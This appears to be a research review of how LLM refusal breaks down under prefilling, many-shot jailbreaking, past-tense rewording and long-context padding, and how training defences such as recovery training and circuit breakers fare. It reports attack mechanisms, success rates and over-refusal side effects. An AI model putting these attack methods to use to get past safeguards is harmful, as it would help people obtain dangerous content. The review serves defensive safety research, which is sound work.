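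A model doesn't always continue in the direction of inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 harmless questions about its preferences and inserted reasoning in favour of the option it didn't usually choose. The model moved away from that option 48.6% of the time. With harmful requests, this kind of resistance would be hard to tell apart from the effects of refusal training that reaches later tokens.

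### When a model reasons before it answers

In a reasoning model, special markers separate the chain of thought from the answer, so each reply has two beginnings. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful content from successful attacks was usually almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful content they read in the reasoning was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. Counting only final answers would give lower success rates for these models.

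These late refusals show that a model can recover after a long stretch of harmful text. They still fit a revised first-token account, in which refusal depends on the first tokens of the answer, wherever the answer begins in the output.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in models without a reasoning stage. They interrupted harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Gemma-2-9B had almost never refused after a 500-token harmful prefill, but with the marker inserted it refused 79% to 94% of requests, depending on the request set. Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95%. They conclude that safety training has concentrated a judgement of harm in these marker tokens. In support, they report that a linear probe on the marker's activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, while a probe on the latest token of the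 reply did consistently worse.

A more modest interpretation of the restored refusals is that the marker starts a new turn, which is where refusal training taught the model to refuse. The harmful text is then something the model has just read and no longer has to continue. Under either interpretation, the model still had the information it needed to refuse, but the prefill had removed the usual place for doing so.

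The tokens just before the answer also seem to matter in reasoning models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a probe that uses a model's activations to estimate how strongly the model leans towards refusal at each point in its reasoning. In poorly aligned models, this estimate stayed high during the reasoning and dropped in the last few tokens before the answer. It dropped little or not at all in better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking. A reasoning model may therefore lean towards refusal for most of its chain of thought and still comply.

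The start of the answer doesn't fully explain refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight reasoning models. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, even the pooled attacks succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually continued the prefilled reasoning by explaining why the request wasn't allowed, then refused in its answer. When the researchers kept the model from reasoning and prefilled the answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%.

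Most of the model's protection therefore came from the reasoning stage. Skipping that stage also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 points, depending on the kind of opening. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning, so the loss may not matter much for those requests. Even with the reasoning stage in use, a prefill that the researchers wrote specifically for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

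These differences suggest that training determines which part of a model's output decides whether it refuses. In the early Llama and Gemma chat models it was the first few tokens of the reply, but in GPT-OSS it appears to be mainly the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) likewise concludes that refusal in reasoning models is "not as cleanly localised or easily bypassed" as in ordinary chat models.

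*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model whose developers deliberately moved the refusal decision ahead of the reply, by training the model to assess each request and commit to a verdict first. The trained and untrained versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the verdict, and the difference then faded. But when the researchers overwrote the verdict, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Someone who can write the verdict may therefore still be able to steer the reply, much as a prefill steers an ordinary chat model.

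## How refusal weakens as examples fill the context

Unlike prefilling, which supplies a few words of a complying reply, many-shot jailbreaking supplies many complete ones before the real request. It became practical during 2023, when context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to up to 10 million.

### Success rates on five models

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults, and malicious requests in four categories. The examples before each question or request showed an assistant behaving in the unwanted way.

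The most complete results are for malicious requests to Claude 2.0. Claude 2.0 also judged whether each reply was a refusal, after being given about a dozen labelled examples. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies.

| Examples in the context | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
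| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues found that, with 205 examples, attacks on Claude 2.0 still failed for 27% to 61% of malicious requests, depending on the category. Their table stops there, but success rates hadn't levelled off even in inputs of nearly 70,000 tokens. They summarize their tests by saying that the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, but "consistently" is too strong for malicious requests.

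Insults took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, all five models gave the harmful answers almost every time after about 128 examples. The comparison between vendors relies mainly on these yes-or-no questions. It shows that all five models copied the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that they would all have given dangerous instructions.

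A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best of the other attacks compared, none of which needed access to the model's internals, succeeded on 2%. The 31% is below the average of about 46% for the four categories above, so the success rate again depends on the choice of requests and judge.

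### A power law for the number of examples

When nearly every attack fails, success rates can't show whether a model is getting closer to complying. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to harmful replies they had prepared in advance. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the prepared reply. A value of 0 means the model is certain to give that reply, and 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so lower values mean a more effective attack. For a long reply, the value can be in the hundreds because every token adds to it. It then measures the probability of one exact wording, so it doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate.

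On the right side, n is the number of examples. With one example, C is the part of the negative log-probability that more examples can remove. Each doubling of n multiplies this part by 2^(−α), so the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks. K is the part that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is 0, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Researchers call C the intercept and α the slope because they set the line's height and steepness.

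Suppose that K is 0 and α is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. To bring the negative log-probability down to a target L, an attacker needs

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

examples. Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Take a yes-or-no question with C = 2, so that a single example gives the harmful answer a probability of about 14%. Reaching 50% takes about 34 examples. If safety training doubles C to 4, the probability after one example falls to about 2%, and reaching 50% takes about 345 examples. If training instead halves α to 0.15 and leaves C at 2, it takes about 1,170.

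A higher intercept therefore protects a model whose context window is too short for the extra examples, but the protection shrinks as windows grow. With K at 0 and any positive slope, enough examples will bring the typical probability of the harmful answer as close to 1 as the attacker wants. A positive K would cap that probability, at about 14% if K were 2.

The formula gives an infinite value when there are no examples (n = 0). Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version stays finite at zero and matched the psychopathy results well even for small n. They acknowledge that it may fit better simply because it has an extra parameter.

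### What moves the intercept and what moves the slope

Anil and colleagues varied the format of the examples. They swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept but left the slope about the same, and the attack seemed to become more effective. They suggest this is a case of mismatched generalization, because the new formats were less like the conversations used in safety training. When they used unrelated words as labels, the model's activations for those words came to resemble its activations for the real labels within a few examples, so the model was using context to identify the speakers.

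On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, Ackerman and Panickssery found that invented role markers flattened the slope on three sets of harmful questions but didn't change it on a fourth set, which used insults. They assumed that the company running the model strips the real markers from user input, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. With as many examples as fit in the context, the substitution alone eliminated the jailbreak on three of the four sets.

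Anil and colleagues varied the format only for insults, where the two studies agree. Their finding that format doesn't change the slope may therefore not hold for harmful questions. The studies disagree about whether a new format helps the attacker, possibly because Llama 3.1 relies more on its special role markers than Claude 2.0 did.

Model size affected the slope in several of Anil and colleagues' tests. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally learned faster from the examples, so an attacker needed fewer. The effect of size depends on the task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changes only the intercept fit the results on two harmless benchmarks but not on the psychopathy questions.

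The content of the requests had less effect on the slope than one might expect. It was similar for all four categories of malicious request, even though their success rates differed widely. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept without reducing the slope. (Later training experiments disagree about whether more targeted training can flatten it.)

Anil and colleagues also combined the examples with a competing-objectives jailbreak that asks the model to open its reply agreeably. This made harmful replies more likely at every context length they tested, so competing objectives and in-context conditioning can add to each other in a single attack.

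### Examples from other topics

An attacker may have no examples on the topic of the real request, so Anil and colleagues tested asking Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after examples on other topics. Examples from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as deception examples. When the request fell in a different category, mixed examples from outside that category usually worked less well than matching ones, but adding more of them still made the attack more successful.

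The simplified Bayesian account, with only two possible assistants, can't explain why narrow examples failed, because in it each harmful answer counts as evidence for the complying assistant, whatever the topic. The account needs more possible assistants, including one that complies only with requests about discrimination. Narrow examples fit that assistant at least as well as one that complies with everything, while examples on mixed topics rule it out.

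This result also limits how much a simple version of mismatched generalization can explain. In that version, refusal fails because safety training didn't include such long conversations. But the model still refused when the narrow examples filled the context with harmful dialogue. Unfamiliar input may weaken refusal, but the model also responds to what the examples have in common.

### Whether the curves reveal a common mechanism

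Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on harmless tasks. When they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 more examples from six question-answering benchmarks, the negative log-probability of the correct answers fell as a power of the number of examples. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, developers may find it hard to prevent the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

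The Bayesian account offers a mechanism for this weakening. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves a related result within a theoretical framework. In that framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Training that makes harmful replies rarer without eliminating them therefore leaves the model open to attack. The proof doesn't show that a list of example dialogues is such a prompt, or that such a prompt would fit in a real context window.

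Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by fitting four formulas to the learning curves of seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error was almost the same for all four, between 0.160 and 0.168 on a normalized scale, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian formula predicted better in small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of a curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

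Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to the fitted Bayesian formula, instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but that behaviour still became dominant with enough examples. This is what the account predicts, but the conclusion depends on interpreting the formula's parameters as real probabilities inside the model. Because the other formulas fit equally well, they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

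A rougher test uses the success rates on Claude 2.0, where the odds of a harmful reply to a deception request rose about 3.6-fold between 16 and 32 examples. Success then reached 37% at 64 examples and 51% at 128. If every further 16 examples had raised the odds by the same factor, as the two-assistant version implies, the rates would have been about 75% and over 99%.

So either later examples had less effect, or the requests differed in how many examples they needed. In the second case, the average would rise slowly even if each request followed the Bayesian formula exactly, because some requests would succeed after a few examples and others only after many more. Separate curves for each request would distinguish between these explanations.

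Some independent evidence suggests that later examples count for less. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind these language models, to infer mathematical functions from examples. With few examples, the networks were about as efficient as the best possible Bayesian learner for the same problem, but they often needed about 1.5 times as many examples to reach high accuracy. This figure may not apply to language models, because the networks were small and the problems artificial, but the result is evidence against treating in-context learning as exact Bayesian inference.

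Power laws can also arise without any explicit reasoning about which assistant is speaking. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy model in which one attention head averages a contribution from each example. The average of n contributions settles towards a fixed value, and the variance of its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Errors in opposite directions cancel in their direct effect on the probability of a harmful reply, which leaves a term proportional to

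1/n

The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. In the toy model, the same law could also come from the special token at the start of the input, whose share of the head's attention shrinks roughly as 1/n as examples accumulate. Since quite different processes can produce similar curves, a shared curve doesn't show that harmful and harmless tasks use the same circuit.

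In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, arguing that reading harmful examples changes a model's computation much as fine-tuning on them would, although its parameters stay fixed. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16. With one example, the activations lay among those for ordinary harmful requests. They moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and with 16 they lay among those for harmless requests.

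This drift is good evidence that examples have a cumulative effect inside the model, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is the cause. The derivation defines the new activation as the result of a fine-tuning step and calculates how far that step would move it, which doesn't show that the model performs the step. The formula also averages the effect over the examples, so without a further assumption it doesn't explain why more examples produce a larger shift.

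The meaning of the drift is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. If the last token Chen and colleagues measured falls just before the reply, where the refusal signal dominates, they may have measured weakening refusal in a model that still recognized the harm. Repeating the measurement with harmless example dialogues would show how much of the drift comes from adding dialogue of any kind.

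### Refusals and warnings in the same context

As expected, examples of refusal counteract examples of compliance, but the size of the effect varies. When Anil and colleagues placed 20 refused requests before an attack with 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54%. The two-assistant account predicts a small change, because 20 refusals would cancel about 20 of the harmful examples if each carried equal weight.

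Warnings before and after the attack had a much larger effect, cutting its success rate to 2%, so Claude 2.0 could still refuse after reading 205 harmful examples. The Bayesian account can accommodate this by treating a warning as very strong evidence about which assistant should answer. The competing-objectives account explains it more directly, because the warning makes the instruction-following objective favor refusal.

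Chen and colleagues report that adding a single refused request after the real one substantially reduced the success of attacks that work through the context. If one refusal at the end does more than 20 at the beginning did in the other study, then position matters, contrary to the simplest Bayesian account, in which the order of the examples makes no difference. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and tests.

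In models such as Llama and Qwen, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens. The added refusal therefore can't move the activation of the real request back towards the harmful region, as Chen and colleagues say it does. It must affect the reply directly, perhaps because it is the most recent pattern in the context.

### Whether length alone weakens refusal

Many-shot attacks also make the input very long, so length itself might weaken refusal. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to requests for harmful tasks. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools over several steps. In the main test, the padding consisted of random tokens placed after the task description.

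Refusal changed in opposite directions in different models. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives its final rate as about 10%, but the results section gives it as half the original rate. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often near the limit of its context window.

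Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero even on harmless tasks, so it could no longer do the harmful tasks it had stopped refusing. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% while its refusals increased. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of these refusals. They also accessed the models through outside services, which may have applied their own filters.

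Padding with ordinary text instead of random tokens gave GPT-4.1-nano higher scores on harmful tasks. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as their contexts grew longer, but it also suggests that, for some models, the material's relevance to the request may matter more than its length.

Models can also keep refusing explicit harmful requests in a long context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both always responded safely when the context stated the harmful goal directly, but did so less reliably when they had to infer it from fragments. Part of this safety came from general caution, since the two versions also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of a set of harmless prompts, while the original model refused 1.6%.

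Length may therefore change how often a model refuses, but the direction depends on the model and the content, whereas harmful examples produced a steady rise in harmful answers in all five models that Anil and colleagues tested. The best evidence against length as the main cause is still that the narrow examples failed, even though those inputs also contained a long run of harmful dialogue.

### The curve in later models

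Ackerman and Panickssery confirmed the power law in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to 48 examples, the most that reliably fitted in the context, and 100 test requests for each number of examples. Four examples were generally ineffective, but 48 left the model highly vulnerable. The law therefore holds beyond the original team's models and code, although this test used a small model from 2024.

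Results on harmless tasks suggest that newer models don't all benefit equally from more examples. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples raised accuracy by about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini but only about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which did worse with 512 examples than with 64. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) found that when models predicted chemical reactions, more examples helped GPT-4.1, hurt Claude 3.5 Haiku and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

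These results don't outright contradict the power law, because they measure accuracy, which can stay the same while the probability of the correct answer rises. A model that already does well with 8 examples also has little left to gain. But the results show that adding examples doesn't always change a model's behaviour, even when safety training isn't counteracting the change.

There is less evidence on how recent proprietary models respond to harmful requests. In the tests on OpenAI's o1 models described earlier, a many-shot attack rarely succeeded on ordinary harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their 2026 experiments, but newer models had replaced both by then. The curves measured in Claude 2.0 and Llama 3.1 can't show how many examples it would take to make a 2026 frontier model comply, or whether any number would be enough.

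Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that the company had already briefed other developers and put mitigations in place on its own systems. If a newer service resists the attack, the cause could be a higher intercept, a flatter slope or a separate filter. Tests at several context lengths could help distinguish the first two, provided the tester can tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals.

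## Training experiments that try to close each gap

Under most of the hypotheses, a failure occurs because safety training left something out, so researchers can test them by adding what was missing. But a model trained on more refusals may refuse more of everything, which would lower the attack success rate without closing any particular gap. The best experiments therefore also measure how often the retrained model declines harmless requests.

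### Adding refusals of past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked past-tense examples. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, paired each with the same short refusal, and kept 50 other requests for testing. They mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in four proportions. The number of refusals stayed the same, so the mix with 2% refusals had about 19,300 ordinary conversations and the mix with 30% had about 900.

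| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, Llama-3 70B judge | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mix gives the best support for mismatched generalization. The attack's success rate fell by 50 points, while wrong refusals rose by only three, so general caution can't explain most of the improvement. The 5% mix stopped the attack altogether, but the model then refused 22 of 100 harmless requests on similar topics, and some of the extra protection may be plain caution. (With only 50 test requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

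It is less clear what the model learned. The over-refusal test used standard harmless requests, so it can't show whether the repaired model also refuses ordinary history questions. The published results for the repaired models also don't cover the future tense, so they don't show whether the training works beyond the grammar in its examples.

*ASGuard* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would. It describes a narrower repair to the attention heads that the past-tense attack exploits. In Llama 3.1 8B, some of these heads became better at telling past from present after the repair, while others lost much of their connection with tense. A model can evidently resist the attack partly by detecting the grammatical change, which is different from recognizing harm however it is worded.

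Mukhopadhyay argues that refusal data consist mostly of present-tense requests and that any model trained on such data will be vulnerable to past-tense ones. That would explain why the weakness appears across vendors, but he didn't test it by training a model. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is better evidence, although it shows only that training on refusals of past-tense requests was enough to fix one model.

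Fixes for translated requests seem to generalize further. The multilingual training by Neuwinger and colleagues also protected the 16 languages they left out of it. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) notes that Deng and colleagues also found fine-tuning effective against the language gap, but that most work on jailbreaks and defences still covers only English.

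### Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

Shallow alignment predicts that a model will resist prefilling if it has practised refusing partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat that practice with 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In training, the model received the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learned to continue with the refusal. The training minimized

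α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where x′ is a harmless instruction, y′ is the original model's answer to it, and α is 0.2. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Only the refusal's tokens count in the first term, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part.

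| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

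The model kept most of its usefulness. In a standard comparison, judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

These results strongly support the shallow alignment explanation. The competing objectives explanation predicted a smaller improvement, because the training left the pressure to continue text fluently in place. The last four rows show that recovery training also helped against attacks absent from the training data. Optimized strings and unusual sampling settings both tend to work by getting the model past its usual refusal opening, so a model that can still refuse later should resist them better, as this one did. But optimized strings still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, so recovery training didn't remove every weakness they exploit.

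The prefilling test was fairly close to the training data, since its openings were at most 40 tokens long, well within the range the model had been trained on. Zhang and colleagues class Claude as deeply aligned, but the longer openings they used on it still worked. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports that prefilling still succeeded 44.5% of the time after a repair designed to restore deep alignment. That test was harder in another way, because fine-tuning on other tasks had already weakened the models' safety.

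Later methods vary the openings more. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) moves recovery training into the chain of thought and uses reinforcement learning. The inserted reasoning leans towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the model has to recover in both cases. It therefore can't earn its reward by refusing everything, as it could if every recovery example ended in refusal. As in the earlier method, the model learns only from the tokens that follow the inserted text.

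Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models to refuse after 86 different prefilled agreeable openings, drawing a new one for each request at every step, and tested them with openings that weren't in the training set. Because their method also trains against removal of the refusal direction, they retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the prefilling part to measure its contribution. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the average score under prefilling was 0.101 for the unmodified model, 0.022 with the full method and 0.062 without the prefilling part. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came without any training on prefilled replies.

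### Flattening the many-shot curve

The prediction for many-shot jailbreaking is less hopeful. If the attack works through in-context conditioning, safety training should raise the power law's intercept but not change its slope.

Anil and colleagues found this for ordinary safety training and then tried training on the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples and tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose, but the slope barely changed. They also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replacing the usual harmful requests with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples so that the reward model would penalize harmful replies. The slope stayed the same, even when these attacks made up half of the training prompts. The constant K, which would limit the attack at any context length, did not shift significantly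 either.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025, although Panickssery had also worked on the earlier study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples of ordinary conversations, number-sequence tasks and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers and half used invented ones. The table gives the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over two judges, when the context held as many examples as would fit (28 for the last set of questions and 48 for the others).

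| Test requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 45% | 2% |
| Insults, same source as the training data | 97% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 22% | 4% |

The slope changed too. In three of the four sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. It still did in the fourth set, which used harmful questions from the training source, but the effect was weaker. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to return in that set at about 256 examples. Fitting that many would take a context roughly four times as long as the 8,192 tokens their model could read. Many current models can read far more than that.

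Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anil and colleagues to the invented role markers. They say that without these markers, the training didn't generalize beyond its own data. But the studies also differ in whether they tested on attacks longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to three times as many, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on harmful-question attacks with 8 to 49 examples and never tested with more than 48. A model could learn to ignore the pattern at the lengths it was trained on and still follow it at longer ones. Training on short attacks with invented markers and testing on much longer ones would help show which explanation is right.

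Even within that range, the result is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account, because lowering the prior odds can't flatten the slope. The training must have reduced how much each harmful example counts as evidence about the assistant, perhaps by teaching the model to treat the inserted dialogue as user-supplied text. The model still learned from context as well as before on an unrelated pattern-learning task, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that developers can block the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning, at least for contexts of this length. The main side effect was on style, since the judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations by more than two to one.

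Ackerman and Panickssery had less success with other repairs. They tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user, but the vectors either had no effect or also disrupted the model's normal use of the context. Training the model on the fake assistant's harmful messages flattened the slope very effectively, but they abandoned this method because the model might also be learning the harmful behaviour.

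### Undoing refusal with a few updates

Conversely, researchers can remove refusal and look at what changed. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, as described earlier, six updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where its errors in predicting those answers had also been largest.

This pattern doesn't prove that alignment was shallow. Any model that refuses from the first word, including one that could also refuse later, gives a harmful answer's first tokens very low probability, so those tokens produce the largest training signal. The speed of the change is more informative. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the content of the harmful answers, so it must have known most of it already.

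Qi and colleagues' follow-up, which held the early predictions in place, is a more direct test. Their training objective multiplies the usual training signal at token t by

w_t = 2 / (1 + (π_new / π_aligned)^β_t)

where π_new and π_aligned are the probabilities that the model in training and the original aligned model give to that token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model raises the token's probability, and a larger β_t makes it shrink faster. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once the model has made a token ten times as likely as before, the weight is about 0.02 at tokens two to five but still about 0.89 at later ones. The model can go on learning the rest of the answer while its opening stays nearly fixed.

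This defense blocked most of the damage from harmful examples and also protected Llama against two subtler attacks. One attack trains the model to identify itself as completely obedient, and the defense cut the resulting rate of harmful responses from 79.5% to 8.1%. The other plants a hidden trigger, and the defense cut the rate when the trigger was present from 90.9% to 10.9%.

The method also helped when the new training data were harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on a summarization task raised Llama's rate of harmful replies to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% under the constraint, and summary quality was nearly the same. The constraint reduced performance more on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

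Much of this model's safety therefore depends on the opening tokens of its responses, but protecting them is not enough. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports a fine-tuning attack that succeeded 92% of the time on Llama-2-7B with the constraint active. Recovery training also protects only partly against fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, fine-tuning it on harmless data removed less of its safety, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

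### Whether one repair closes another gap

If the four failures had a single cause, repairing one should weaken the others. Few researchers have tested this. None of the repairs described so far has published results on all four failures, and the past-tense and many-shot repairs have results only on the attacks they targeted. The closest evidence comes from broader defences that researchers have tested against several attacks.

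*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) covers two of the four gaps. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it comply, and trains the model to refuse despite them. The researchers tested the result against prefilling and against many-shot attacks combined with optimized strings. These attacks had succeeded on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat 27.7% and 20.8% of the time, respectively. Their best version was the most robust on average across all the attacks. Even if it improved on both of these, that would be weak evidence of a common cause, because a defence this broad could repair two separate faults.

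The same is true of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which averages its results over six attacks, including prefilling. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal representations of harmful content, so in principle they can stop an answer that has already begun. In one example with a prefilled harmful opening, the later layers' activations grew sharply once the model started generating.

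Brugere and colleagues tested several defences under both prefilling and removal of the refusal direction. Removing the direction isn't one of the four failures, but the comparison shows whether protecting one part of the refusal mechanism protects another. Two of the defences, ART and ReFAT, train a model to keep refusing after that removal. ReFAT comes from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which didn't test it against any of the four failures. The table gives average harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

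| Defence | Refusal direction removed | Reply prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.101 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.002 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.098 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.302 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.528 |
| INSEP, retrained in full | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| INSEP without practice openings | 0.270 | 0.062 |
| INSEP without the term protecting the refusal direction | 0.381 | 0.010 |

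ART made the model much more resistant to attacks that remove the refusal direction, but three times as vulnerable to prefilling. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harm from prefilling but left the model open to attacks that remove the refusal direction. One weakness can therefore shrink while the other grows, which is hard to explain if they are the same fault.

The two gaps aren't fully independent. Removing the practice openings from INSEP raised harm from direction removal about fivefold, so learning to refuse after an agreeable opening also made refusal harder to delete. Removing the term that protects the refusal direction didn't make prefilling more effective, so that term gave no similar benefit against prefilling.

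The comparison has some weaknesses. Brugere and colleagues compared their own method with others that they ran at published default settings, and further tuning improved most of those other methods. Circuit breakers may have had no effect because the default settings didn't suit Qwen. Each prefilling score comes from only three training runs. These problems are less likely to explain why ART improved one score so much while worsening the other.

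Transfer can also depend on the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method that gives a model extra internal features for refusal but doesn't use prefilled replies. The training cut the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B prefilling still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time. The paper concludes that some models may also need training on prefilled replies.

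The best evidence on whether training against other attacks also protects against past-tense requests comes from R2D2, the model trained to resist optimized strings. *HarmBench* (2024) found that those strings worked on it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. But rewording in the past tense succeeded on 98% of the requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. They didn't test the same model without this training, so the training may have helped slightly, but it didn't close the gap. *HarmBench* also found that the protection was weaker against attacks unlike those used in training, and it suggests training on several kinds of attack at once.

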